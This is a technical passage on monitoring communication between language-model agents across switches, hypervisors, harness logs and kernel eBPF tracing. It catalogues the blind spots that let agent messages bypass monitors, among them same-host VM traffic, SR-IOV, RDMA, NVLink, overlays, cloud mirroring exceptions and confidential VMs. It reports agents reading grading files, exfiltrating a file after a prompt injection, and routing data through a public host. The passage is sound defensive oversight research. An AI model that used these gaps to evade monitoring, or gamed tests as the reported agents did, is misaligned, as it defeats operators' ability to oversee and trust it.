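An operator can also monitor traffic from the host without looking inside any VM. A monitor at the virtual switch receives packets with addresses, ports and sizes in a standard format, so it doesn't need to find them in memory. *On Benchmarking Intrusion Detection Systems in Virtualized Environments* observes that the semantic gap is mainly a problem for host intrusion detection. Network intrusion detection monitors normally tap a network card that several VMs share and watch all those VMs at once.

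On Host 1, the monitor fills in the cells for A and B that were missing from the physical switch's traffic matrix. It also makes the sender easier to identify, because each VM's virtual card has its own port on the virtual switch. The operator can therefore attribute a packet to A's VM even if the VM's address has changed. If A and B encrypt their messages, though, the monitor provides only the same times, sizes and addresses as a physical switch would.

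Spreading the work was another reason Garfinkel and Rosenblum gave for moving network monitors onto the hosts. Each host would analyse only its own traffic, which might allow more complicated checks than one central monitor could manage.

The two methods can support each other. If two agents run as separate processes in the same VM, the virtual switch can't distinguish them, but introspection can find the process that owns a connection. Neither the virtual nor the physical switch helps if the agents run in a single process. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes harnesses in which a parent agent and its subagents share memory, so a message from parent to subagent need not cross any network.

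### What introspection adds for language-model agents

Bauman and colleagues define a security monitor as a function:

M(S, P) → {True, False}

The result is True if the current state of the system, S, satisfies a policy, P. For rootkit detection, S might be a kernel table and P the requirement that nobody has changed it. Introspection suits this check because the monitor can compare the table with a known good copy.

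For agents, S includes sentences and tool calls, and P is much harder to write. "Please run the tests" is a harmless request in most conversations, but it could be part of a plan to damage a system if A has altered the tests. Introspection can supply a more trustworthy copy of the sentence, but a person or a program still has to judge what it means.

No published work appears to apply introspection to the messages of language-model agents. Recent introspection research still concentrates on intruders in the operating system. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), for example, restores introspection for a type of confidential VM, whose memory the hypervisor can't read. One intended use is protecting servers that run language models, but the paper tests the system in a simulator against one rootkit, where it detected the rootkit's hidden processes and kernel changes.

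AI papers that use the word "hypervisor" don't always mean introspection. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for isolating dangerous AI models, with specially designed hardware and physical fail-safes. In *AgentVisor* (2026), the hypervisor is a layer that audits an agent's tool calls, so it works with text directly and doesn't examine a VM's memory.

Small VMs for individual agents are much more common. According to Wu and colleagues, cloud platforms now run each agent's task in its own microVM, a VM with few virtual devices that starts quickly. This makes it easier to attribute activity to a task, but the hypervisor still can't easily interpret what is happening inside the VM.

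Wu and colleagues encountered that difficulty while trying to save memory. From outside the VM, a harness waiting for the model looks much like a tool that has finished, because neither is using its memory. The host should keep the harness's memory and discard the tool's. Tide solves this with software inside the VM that reports which is which. On six tasks with three harnesses, it reduced the memory in use by 34 to 45% and lengthened the harness's running time by 1 to 5%. Reporting from inside works well here because there is little to gain from a false report. A monitor can't rely on such reports if the agent might try to hide something.

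*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) takes the opposite approach and records only what leaves the VM. Each job runs in a microVM with no network card. Software on the host controls the remaining channels, which carry the operator's commands in and network connections and finished file changes out. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, decides whether to allow each action and signs a record of the decision. In a demonstration run, it recorded 46 decisions, seven on commands and 39 on connections.

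Ghosh did not put a monitor in the VM because an agent with full privileges there could stop it or feed it false information. As a result, the system doesn't record activity that stays inside the VM. A script that runs a hundred commands appears as one command, plus anything those commands send through an exit. The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but these were Ghosh's own scripted tests. He has not measured the system's effect on speed or tested it with a capable agent that was trying to escape.

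The system's proxy on the host keeps real passwords and keys out of the VM and adds them to outgoing requests, so it must decrypt those requests. If the operator protects the model provider's key in this way, the agent's calls to its model pass through the proxy in readable form. A typical call contains the conversation so far, including messages from other agents, and the reply contains the next tool call. A monitor at the proxy would get this text in order, with each speaker labelled, without having to reconstruct it from the VM's memory.

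Although introspection can access all of memory, it would therefore be most useful for text that never reaches the model, such as a message that A's own program sends to B, and for checking the endpoint's records. Livewire compares memory with the output of the VM's own tools, and a monitor here could compare memory with the harness's log. If the kernel has an open connection to B that no tool call in the log explains, the operator has a reason to investigate.

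Checking that nobody has altered the harness would be harder. Livewire compared the fixed code of compiled programs with clean copies, but a harness written in Python is data to the interpreter that runs it. The monitor could confirm that the interpreter was intact and still miss a change to the harness.

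## What can a monitor at the endpoint see?

A monitor at the endpoint can sit in the harness or in the operating-system kernel. The harness carries text between the model and its tools, so a monitor there can read prompts, tool calls and messages before any encryption. The kernel starts the programs, opens the files and makes the connections that follow from those tool calls. In the three-host example, A and B each have their own VM with its own kernel, while C and D have separate harnesses but share Host 2's kernel.

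### The harness log

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) describes the usual harness log as a series of steps, each with the model's reasoning, the action it took and the result. In one example, an agent had to find the made-up references in a bibliography. The log shows that three entries had odd-looking identifiers, that a public database returned no clear match for them, and that the other lookups failed. The agent reported those three entries and passed all nine tests. A reader of the log can tell that the answer was correct but rested on weak evidence, which would be very hard to work out from packets or memory.

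The agent's reasoning isn't always available. Bühler and colleagues point out that some model providers return it encrypted. The log then contains the agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them.

Harness logs are often nested. *A²E* (2026), a system for auditing agents, uses the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The format's basic unit is the span, which records an operation's start time, end time, status and some context. The span for a whole run contains spans for model calls and tool calls, so an overseer can find the model call that led to a particular tool call and see how long each took.

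For agents that communicate, the most useful log entries are the messages. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) converts the logs of several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, to one format. A tool-call entry has the tool's name, arguments and result, and a message entry has the sender, recipient and content. Each entry also identifies the agent and the run. If an agent broadcasts a message, the converter writes a separate entry for each recipient. A's sentence about the parser would be a single entry that names both A and C, whereas the network switch had only addresses.

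An operator can also count these entries. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends comparing message rates and each agent pair's error rate with a baseline. It warns that operators who track only processor, memory and network use will miss these signals. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests also recording the plan and permission behind each tool call, so that an investigator could find every call an agent made with a certain permission after its plan changed.

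Even a detailed log of this kind leaves out some of the harness's work. According to *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), an agent's log includes what the model received and returned but doesn't fully expose the processing in between. For example, a harness might shorten a long message from A before C's model reads it. The paper's system adds a second log of the arguments and return values of selected functions inside the harness.

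### Tracing in the kernel

Programs can't open a file or start another program without asking the kernel, so a monitor in the kernel can record these requests whether or not the harness logs them. On Linux, the usual tool is eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which runs small programs inside the kernel. Engineers first developed it to filter network packets. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, explain how it works:

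1. Someone with sufficient privileges loads a monitoring program. A part of the kernel called the verifier examines it first, and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use only valid memory.
2. The program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel's code such as the start of a new process or the opening of a file.
3. Whenever that event occurs, the kernel runs the program. It can record which process caused the event and keep notes for later events in tables called maps.
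4. The program puts its record in a buffer, and ordinary software outside the kernel collects it.

The checks keep these programs small. Each has only 512 bytes of stack space, so most tools interpret events outside the kernel. Because the programs respond to events, they can record even a script that runs for a few milliseconds.

The verifier protects the kernel from a faulty monitoring program. It does not protect the monitor if someone else controls the kernel, and Cui and colleagues assume that nobody does. Windows has a similar facility, Event Tracing for Windows, which *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends for the same purpose.

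### One tool call and six processes

Suppose C reads A's message and runs the tests. C's harness log has one entry for this, which shows that at 14:03:10 agent C called the shell tool with the command `sh run_tests.sh` and the result was "48 tests passed". The kernel on Host 2 records more, as shown below with invented process numbers and files.

| Process | Started by | Files and connections |
|---|---|---|
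| 4101 `sh` | C's harness | Reads `run_tests.sh` |
| 4102 `curl` | 4101 | Connects to Host 3, writes `parser.tar.gz` |
| 4103 `tar` | 4101 | Writes 14 files to `parser/` |
| 4104 `gzip` | 4103 | Reads `parser.tar.gz` |
| 4105 `python` | 4101 | Reads `parser/`, writes `results.txt` |
| 4106 `curl` | 4101 | Reads `results.txt`, connects to Host 3 |

The script downloads the parser from the file store, unpacks it, tests it and uploads the results, which D and any other agent with permission can then read. C has made information available to them without its model writing a message, and its harness log has no record of the file store. An overseer with only that log would have to find the script and read it to learn about the upload.

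The kernel's record doesn't include A's request, so a reader can't tell from it why C ran the script. If `curl` encrypts its connection, the record includes the store's address and the amount of data transferred, but not the file's name in the store.

Bühler and colleagues cite a similar, real exchange that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Several agents had to build a spreadsheet together using only local files. A fault prevented them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. A kernel monitor would have recorded the connections to that service even if a script had made them.

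Sysdig, which sells monitoring for both positions, reports about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The announcement doesn't say which agents or tasks this figure comes from. The ratio must depend heavily on the work, since reading one file takes a single process and compiling a large program can take thousands. A high ratio is therefore not a sign of trouble by itself.

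Bühler and colleagues offer better evidence that the extra detail is useful. Their system, AgentSpy, runs an agent in a small VM and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. They gave Codex 77 tasks with each of three models and ran each task three times. Among tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they found behavior that the test results alone would not have shown. There was activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, and in 7% the agent had read the files used for grading.

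They also wrote fixed rules for forbidden actions, such as reading private keys. The general rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. With so few runs, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 6% per run. An operator with thousands of runs a day would need a much tighter bound on that rate.

Fixed rules work best for actions that are wrong in any context. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent is allowed to query a database and send email. If the agent reads customer records and then emails an outside address, it may be leaking data or doing what its user asked. To tell which, an overseer needs to see the user's request as well as the actions, which means connecting the two endpoint records.

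### How AgentSight links messages to system events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes this connection without changing the harness. It uses eBPF to collect both sides. One program hooks the encryption library functions that the harness calls to send and receive data, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent's process or its descendants.

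Software outside the kernel then uses three signals to link a model's reply to the events that follow:

- Process lineage traces each process back through its parents to the agent.
- Temporal proximity looks for events in a short window after the reply, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply in the arguments of later system calls.

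In the example, the reply from C's model contains `sh run_tests.sh`. If process 4101 starts 80 milliseconds later with the same command, all three signals connect it to C. Process 4106 might start nine seconds later to upload `results.txt`, a name that never appeared in the reply. By then the time window has closed, and the text doesn't match, but process lineage still connects the upload to C.

Once AgentSight has assembled the linked events, it passes them to a second language model, which looks for risks and explains its findings.

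Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight in three case studies. In one, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model detected the loop.

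In the third case study, six Claude Code subagents developed software together. AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after linking. These showed that agents working on the interface and agents working on the tests sometimes blocked each other, because both needed the same locked files and kept retrying. Zheng and colleagues concluded that clearer roles could save time and tokens.

This is useful evidence that endpoint records can reveal how agents affect one another through shared files. It is weaker evidence about communication, because the paper reports delays and retries but doesn't test whether AgentSight would detect one agent passing information to another. The case studies also give no rate of missed detections or false alarms. Process lineage can tell agents apart only if each has its own process. If a parent agent and its subagents share a process, as they do in some harnesses, AgentSight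 has to rely on the other two signals.

AgentSight slowed Claude Code only slightly in tests, adding 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a repository, an average of 2.9%. Each figure comes from three runs with the tool and three without. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later measured AgentSight on similar tasks with five runs each and found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The individual figures are less certain than the average suggests, because an agent may take a different number of steps each time it does the same task.

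*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* recommends giving each action an identifier and passing it to the tool's processes and logs. An operator who controls the harness could do this and rely less on inference to link actions to processes and log entries, but it requires changes to the harness, which AgentSight was designed to make unnecessary.

### Effects that outlast the tool call

Zheng and colleagues claim that their three signals definitively establish cause and effect. Bao and colleagues disagree because matching text only suggests that two events concern the same file. They also point out that AgentSight follows only the agent's family of processes and looks for effects soon after the reply. If an agent leaves a file and an unrelated process uses it hours later, AgentSight can't link the two.

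Agents that communicate through files create exactly this situation. Cui and colleagues deal with it by marking files as well as processes. Their monitor, Agent-Warden, starts with a mark on the agent's process. When information may have passed from u to v, it applies one rule:

mark(v) = mark(v) OR mark(u)

A marked process passes the mark to any process it starts and any file it writes, and a marked file passes the mark to any process that reads it. When a marked process ends, its parent also gets the mark, in case the parent used its result. If C writes `notes.txt` on Host 2 and a backup program reads the file an hour later, the backup program gets the mark even though C never started it.

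In the main test, an agent's script wrote a file, another program renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later started a program that read it. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside the agent's application, did not record the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the monitor on two types of processor. It slowed a demanding artificial workload by 0.2 to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues designed the chain in advance, so the result confirms that the rules work as intended but doesn't measure how well the monitor handles unplanned behaviour.

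The main risk is that marks spread too widely. A program that reads a marked file but doesn't use its contents still gets the mark and passes it on to any file it writes. On a busy machine, a large share of files could end up associated with the agent. The prototype also tracks only ordinary files and when processes start and end, so it wouldn't mark a direct message from C to D.

AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues' tool, replaces the mark with a label for the particular exchange with the model. It starts a new label with each independent prompt, which limits the spread, and keeps a reference to the old one. In one of its two case studies, an agent session left an instruction in a file, and a separate session later read and followed it. AgentLoupe traced the second session's action to the first. It provides more detail than the mark but slowed the three tasks by 4.5 to 8%. Bao and colleagues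 haven't measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

That case study resembles the path from A to D, except that both of its sessions ran on the same machine, whose kernel kept the labels. A writes its file to Host 3 from a VM on Host 1, and D reads it from Host 2, so no endpoint kernel handles both the write and the read. To connect the two, an operator would have to compare records from both endpoints or look at the file store itself.

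### Endpoints without a collector

All of these tools need collection software on the endpoint, and many endpoints have none. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes an open-source collector for harness logs that supports products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. For Cursor, it gets only the details that Cursor makes available. The collector records nothing when an employee uses an unsupported harness or writes a short script that calls a model. Even on a supported product, the operator may have chosen a setting that omits prompt text.

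A kernel monitor doesn't need the harness's support, but someone still has to install it and specify which processes belong to an agent. To read prompts the way AgentSight does, it also has to hook the encryption functions the harness uses.

The effect of missing collectors depends on how agents communicate. A direct message passes through two endpoints, and a harness log at either end can record it. If a share c of agents have collectors and agents contact one another at random, the share of direct messages with at least one record is:

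1 - (1 - c)²

When one agent leaves a file for another, an overseer needs records of both the write and the read to establish the exchange. If endpoints are the only source of records, and c is the share of agents with collectors, the overseer can establish c² of these exchanges. With collectors on three-quarters of the agents, that is about 56% of exchanges through files, compared with about 94% of direct messages. The 94% could be far too high, because real agents don't choose contacts at random. The agents without collectors may well belong to one team and talk mostly to each other.

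Agents that belong to another organisation are harder to monitor, because the operator can't install anything on their endpoints. If A negotiates with a supplier's agent, A's harness can log both sides of the conversation, but the supplier holds any record of what its agent then does with A's message. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify customers' identities and retrieve their credit histories. The records of this work are spread among several organisations that don't share them.

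The same problem can affect an organisation's own agents if another company hosts them. The host controls the harness and the kernel, and the customer gets only the logs the host exports. Agent Beacon receives nothing from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, until an administrator turns on the export.

### Instances that come and go

Coverage can also change during the day. Many services use automatic scaling, which starts extra copies of an agent when demand rises and removes them when it falls. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn that the new copies may have different logging and monitoring from the rest of the fleet. They compiled the paper's catalogue of 193 threats with the help of generative AI and an expert reviewer. The paper explains how this gap could arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

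Suppose an operator has ten agents, all with collectors, and on a busy afternoon the scaling software adds 30 copies from an old template that has no collector. The share of agents with collectors falls from 100% to 25%. By the formulas above, the operator would have a record of about 44% of direct messages and could establish about 6% of exchanges through files. A dashboard that lists only working collectors would still show ten out of ten, so the operator would have to compare it with the scaling software's list of running copies to notice the gap.

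A monitor in Host 2's kernel covers every new container on that host from the moment it starts, but the template for each new VM or host must include a collector. A harness collector has to be in every new copy, wherever it runs.

Short-lived copies can lose records even when they have a collector. Nguyen and colleagues note that software often writes log entries with a delay, so a copy that crashes may lose its last entries. If C's container crashes just after the upload to the file store, its harness log may end before the test run. The monitor in Host 2's kernel runs outside the container and would still have a record of the six processes, but A's message and the reasoning of C's model could be lost.

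## What do virtualisation and shared hardware hide?

A monitor can record only the messages that pass through the switch, kernel or region of memory it watches. Virtualisation and shared hardware often give messages a shorter route that bypasses the monitor. Engineers built most of these routes for speed or privacy, so an operator can lose coverage without any agent trying to avoid oversight.

### Traffic between virtual machines on one host

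When A sends B a message, the packets stay inside Host 1, so a monitor at the physical switch cannot record them. Congdon, Fischer and Mohapatra, who proposed one of the remedies, warn that administrators' usual tools for controlling access, detecting viruses and measuring traffic miss this traffic. Mirzoev and Yang (2014) say in *Securing Virtualized Datacenters* that intrusion detection systems on a physical network miss it too.

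Divided responsibility can make the gap harder to notice. According to Congdon and colleagues, server administrators often configure the virtual switches while network administrators manage the physical ones. A team that reads only the physical switch's traffic matrix may mistake an empty cell for a lack of communication.

The simplest remedy is port mirroring at the virtual switch. Mirzoev and Yang suggest a dedicated security VM that examines the other VMs' traffic through programming interfaces in the hypervisor. The security VM uses the host's processor time, especially if every packet has to pass through it. When Congdon and colleagues put a firewall in a VM on the same server as two communicating VMs, throughput was far lower and delay far higher than with a firewall on a separate server or at the physical switch. A monitor that works from copies wouldn't delay the packets, but it would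 still compete with the agents for processor time.

### Out to the physical switch and back

Instead of moving the monitor, the operator can move the traffic, sending A's packets out to the physical switch and back to Host 1. An ordinary Ethernet switch won't do this, because it never forwards a packet through the port on which the packet arrived. A tutorial by IEEE 802 (2009), the committee that sets standards for local networks, listed this rule as a gap to close. Congdon and colleagues proposed an exception to the rule, along with a replacement for the virtual switch called a Virtual Ethernet Port Aggregator (VEPA):

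1. A's packet reaches the VEPA, which sends every outgoing packet to the physical switch, even one for a VM on the same host.
2. The packet arrives at a port in "hairpin" mode, which allows the physical switch to send it back the way it came. A monitor at the switch can copy or block it here.
3. The VEPA looks up the destination in a table of its VMs' hardware addresses and delivers the packet to B. If the packet is a broadcast to every machine, the VEPA leaves out A, so that A doesn't receive its own message.

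According to IEEE 802.1's *802.1Qbg*, the IEEE approved a standard in May 2012 for sending traffic between VMs out to the neighbouring switch and back, partly so that the switch could apply its security and statistics functions to that traffic. The standard's name for this is reflective relay. Juniper Networks' *Reflective Relay on Switches* explains that an administrator has to configure it on the physical switch's port, so both the server and the switch must support it.

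The detour can slow traffic. On servers with one-gigabit network cards, Congdon and colleagues measured 11.7% less throughput and 30.5% more delay between two VMs on one host than with an ordinary virtual switch. When they added firewall rules, which the virtual switch had to apply in software, its throughput fell by 18% and its delay rose by 35.6%, making it the slower option. That hardware is long out of date, but the detour still uses the host's cable in both directions. If A sends B six gigabits per second over a ten-gigabit cable, only four remain in each direction for other traffic. Text messages between agents wouldn't come close to that rate, though large files might.

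Unlike a virtual switch, the physical switch also can't identify which VM's port a packet came from. It has to rely on the hardware address in the packet, which software in the VM may be able to change. A VEPA can check that address against the VM's configuration, but the check is optional. If A and B encrypt their messages, routing them through the physical switch reveals only their times, sizes and addresses.

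Slides presented to IEEE 802 (2010) suggested letting the virtual switch keep forwarding local traffic and having the physical switch query it for statistics on that traffic. For encrypted messages, those statistics might be nearly as useful as routing the messages through the physical switch. But the statistics would come from the host, so the operator would have to trust the host's count.

### Containers on a shared kernel

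Messages between C and D stay inside Host 2, which has no hypervisor, so only its kernel and the two harnesses can record them.

Many operators run their containers inside VMs. The hypervisor's virtual switch still misses traffic between containers in the same VM, because it receives only traffic that leaves the VM. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, groups them into Pods and calls each machine a node. According to Google Cloud's *Packet Mirroring*, customers must turn on a setting called intranode visibility to copy traffic between Pods on one node. Even with this setting on, containers in the same Pod, which share a network address, can exchange messages that never leave the Pod.

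Another approach gives each container its own kernel on top of a hypervisor. Alex Zenla, founder of the security company Edera, which sells such a system, told LinuxInsider that a critical bug in a shared kernel can undermine both the isolation between containers and eBPF-based defences. Separate kernels would limit that damage and create a monitoring point in the hypervisor, but a monitor in one kernel could no longer cover both C and D.

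### Packets inside packets

Data centres often run virtual networks, or overlays, on top of the physical network, so that VMs on different hosts can communicate as if they were on the same local network. The sending host wraps each packet in a second packet addressed to the receiving host, which unwraps it. In VXLAN, a common format, the wrapper adds 50 bytes and includes a number that identifies the virtual network.

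Suppose A sends C the sentence about the parser over an overlay between Hosts 1 and 2. The inner packet is addressed from A to C, but the outer packet is addressed from Host 1 to Host 2. The physical switch forwards packets by their outer addresses, and an ordinary flow record shows only that Host 1 contacted Host 2. The traffic matrix therefore shows A and B as one sender and C and D as one recipient.

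The overlay has a similar effect to address translation but is easier to undo, because the original addresses remain inside the packet. A monitor with full copies of the packets can unwrap them and restore the separate rows and columns, unless the hosts also encrypt the overlay. It needs the virtual network's number as well as the addresses, since two virtual networks may use the same private addresses for different machines.

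Packet sampling captures less content when traffic runs over an overlay network. If a switch keeps the first 128 bytes of each sampled packet, typical headers take up 54 of them without an overlay and 104 with one, so the overlay cuts the captured content from 74 bytes to 24.

The operator also has to know which host each VM is running on at any moment. *ISO/IEC/IEEE 8802-1Q:2020/Amd 3:2021* extends the standard method for discovering VMs to overlay networks and covers VMs that move between hosts.

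### Hardware that bypasses the host's software

With an ordinary virtual switch, software on the host handles every packet. Single-root I/O virtualisation (SR-IOV) removes that step. The physical network card appears as several smaller cards, and the hypervisor assigns one to each VM. The VM then exchanges packets directly with the card, so a monitor at the virtual switch receives none of them.

Microsoft describes the bypass as an advantage in its documentation for Accelerated Networking, Azure's version of the technique, because the host uses less processor time on traffic and the hardware enforces the network's policies. The feature applies only to VMs that have it enabled, so a virtual-switch monitor may cover some VMs on a host and miss others.

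A's packets to C still cross the physical switch, but its packets to B may not, because an SR-IOV card usually contains a small switch. Congdon and colleagues complained that the cards of their day lacked access control lists and anomaly detection. Newer cards can do much more. Microsoft has moved much of Azure's virtual network software onto programmable cards, and a DPU can run a monitor. Monitoring features can still arrive later than the faster hardware. For example, Microsoft's *Network optimized virtual machine connection acceleration (Preview)* lists flow logging as unsupported during the preview on the VM sizes it covers.

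Remote direct memory access (RDMA) also bypasses the operating system. The network cards of two machines copy data directly between the memory of two programs. Each kernel helps set up the connection and reserve the memory, but is not involved in the transfers. A monitor in Host 2's kernel might record that C opened an RDMA connection, but not when C used it or how much data it sent. If the machines run RDMA over Ethernet, the physical switch still forwards the data. Many AI clusters instead use a separate InfiniBand network, which needs its own monitoring equipment.

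GPU interconnects such as Nvidia's NVLink carry data directly from one GPU to another, without crossing a network card or an Ethernet switch. The kernel doesn't handle the individual transfers either, so monitors at the physical switch, the virtual switch and the kernel all miss the content. Zenla considers GPU security a decade behind that of ordinary processors. She told LinuxInsider that products which bypass the processor and operating system lose firewalls, network policies and eBPF visibility. Her company sells a remedy, and the interview includes no measurements of the GPU problem, but the loss of these safeguards follows from how the hardware works.

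Most agents don't need access to a GPU or an RDMA card. An agent that edits files and calls a remote model can work in a VM without either, and withholding the hardware is much easier than monitoring it. Agents that train models or write GPU programs are harder to deal with, but the operator can still place them on GPUs that share no interconnect and record which VM had which device.

Shared processors and caches can also carry information that no traffic monitor records.

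### Virtual machines that move

Live migration transfers a running VM to another host, usually to balance the load or free a machine for maintenance. *Emerging Security Challenges of Cloud Virtual Infrastructure* warns that it makes the layout of a network unpredictable. If A moves from Host 1 to a new Host 4, a monitor in A's harness moves with it, but the monitor in Host 1's hypervisor can no longer observe A, though it still observes B. If Host 4 has no monitor, nothing beneath A's operating system observes the VM.

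Migration also changes the physical switch's coverage. A's messages to B now cross the switch, so a cell that was "not visible" starts to fill. Conversely, if migration puts two agents from different hosts on the same one, their traffic disappears from the switch, and an overseer could wrongly conclude that they had stopped communicating. The operator needs a log of every move to tell the difference.

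The safest arrangement is to run the same monitor on every host that might receive an agent's VM. Mirzoev and Yang point out that most virtualisation products can't migrate a running VM to a host without access to the storage that holds it, so an operator can limit the number of hosts that need the monitor by restricting access to that storage. Another option is to forbid migration, as Azure currently does for VMs whose traffic it mirrors, but the provider may then have to interrupt those VMs when it repairs a host.

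### Traffic mirroring in public clouds

A cloud customer can't attach a tap to the provider's switches or install a monitor in its hypervisor. The large providers instead offer mirroring services, which copy a VM's packets to a collector that the customer runs. Google Cloud copies packets at the VM rather than on the network, so it also captures traffic between two VMs on the same host. Azure's service also copies the content of packets, while Azure's flow logs keep only metadata (de Droog, 2026, *A demonstration of Virtual Network TAP*). The Azure mirroring service was still in preview in April 2026.

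All the services have exceptions. The table draws on AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations*, Google Cloud's *Use Packet Mirroring* and its Packet Mirroring overview, and Microsoft's documentation.

| Service | Traffic it doesn't copy | Restrictions on the monitored VMs |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Traffic Mirroring | Metadata requests, address assignment and lookup, clock synchronisation, Windows activation | Certain machine types only; no IPv6-only subnets |
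| Google Cloud Packet Mirroring | Metadata requests, traffic for services published through Private Service Connect, and IPv6 unless the customer adds a filter | One project, network and region per policy; at most 50 named VMs, five subnets or five tags |
| Azure virtual network TAP | IPv6, inbound traffic from Private Link Service | No VMs in encrypted virtual networks; no v6 VM sizes; no live migration |

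The metadata requests in the first two rows go to a service that gives a VM its settings and often its temporary passwords. An operator can record those requests only at the endpoint.

Copies also use the VM's bandwidth. If one gigabit per second comes in and one goes out, AWS counts four, two for the traffic and two for the copies. If the VM exceeds its limit, AWS drops the copies first, so the record is least complete when the agent is busiest. AWS may also cut the end off the copy of a long packet, because it adds a 54-byte wrapper that can make the copy too large for the collector. The customer can prevent this by setting a lower maximum packet size on the monitored VM.

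Google Cloud collects every packet twice if it mirrors both the sender and the recipient. Unless the operator removes the duplicates or mirrors only one direction, the totals in a traffic matrix will double for some pairs but not others. Selecting VMs by subnet suits fleets that grow and shrink during the day, because Google Cloud then mirrors every new VM in the subnet automatically.

Google Cloud's hypervisors encrypt traffic between VMs, but the customer's mirrored copy is readable unless the VM's own software encrypted it. Azure can't mirror a VM in a virtual network with encryption turned on, so the customer has to choose between mirroring and encryption. Microsoft marks the ban on live migration as temporary but doesn't say the same about the restriction on encrypted networks.

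Support for traffic mirroring also varies by region, so customers should check the documentation for their own. AWS's *Understand traffic mirror session concepts*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists the P5 family of GPU machines as supported. The edition for China excludes P5 and all bare-metal machines, which customers rent without a hypervisor. An operator who moved agents from the European cloud to China could therefore lose the mirror.

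### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential VM prevents introspection by design. The processor encrypts the VM's memory, so neither the hypervisor nor anyone who controls it can read the contents.

AMD's version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Each VM has its own key, and the memory controller encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes three generations of SEV. The first kept only memory secret, and the second extended this to the processor's registers. The third, SEV-SNP, also protects the VM from a hypervisor that tries to corrupt its memory, replay old contents or rearrange them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that this design treats the hypervisor as an adversary and never gives it the keys.

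Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), also encrypts each VM's memory and puts a small module signed by Intel between the VM and the hypervisor. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU and encrypts the data passing between it and the VM. If an agent's model runs on a GPU in this mode, the host can't read the prompts there either.

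If the operator moved A into a SEV-SNP VM, introspection would no longer work. But the virtual switch would still handle A's packets, and the hypervisor could still measure the VM's processor use or stop the VM.

The tenant, who rents the VM, has good reason to want a confidential VM, which hides its memory from the host. Agents keep prompts, customer records and passwords in memory, and an introspection monitor that can search for messages between agents can also search for passwords. Without a confidential VM, the tenant would have to trust every administrator with access to the monitor, and anyone who broke into it could read the same data. However, the host may be responsible for what its tenants' agents do to other people. With confidential VMs, it would have to judge those agents by their traffic, which is probably encrypted.

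How much confidential VMs hinder monitoring depends on who runs the agents. An operator that owns Host 1 can run its agents in ordinary VMs and keep introspection. A public cloud's customer never had access to the hypervisor, so using a confidential VM doesn't reduce the customer's own monitoring. The conflict between confidentiality and monitoring is most serious when a provider, or a regulator who depends on the provider, wants to oversee a customer's agents. AMD's design includes a debugging setting that lets the host read a VM's memory, but a tenant who accepts it gives up that confidentiality.

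Attestation offers a partial way out. It lets someone outside the VM check what software the VM started with:

1. As the VM starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip computes a fingerprint, or measurement, of its initial contents.
2. The security processor signs a report that contains the measurement.
3. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.
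4. If they match, the owner sends the VM its passwords and other sensitive data. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) describes this order of events for AMD's system.

An overseer could use the same steps to check for a monitor. The host and the tenant would agree on a VM image that includes one, and the file store could refuse connections from any agent whose VM didn't match. The host still couldn't see inside the VM, but it would have evidence that the records came from software it had approved. The tenant could inspect that software beforehand to see what it reports.

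For this to work, the measurement has to cover the monitor, but it often doesn't. *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (2025) finds that the measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware, the first software to run in the VM. Two VMs with the same firmware could then produce the same measurement even if only one contained a monitor. A set of patches called measured direct boot extends the measurement to the software that loads next. Even then, the measurement covers only the VM's startup, so it can't show that the monitor is still working an hour later.

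The monitor therefore needs protection from the agent inside the VM. SEV-SNP can divide a VM into four privilege levels, and an operating system at a lower level could not access a monitor at the highest. This resembles the protected region in Secure In-VM Monitoring, except that the processor enforces the boundary instead of the hypervisor. *PS-UIE* (2026) uses this kind of privilege separation to check the integrity of programs inside confidential VMs. The semantic gap would remain, as it does in Secure In-VM Monitoring.

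### Four paths and five monitoring points

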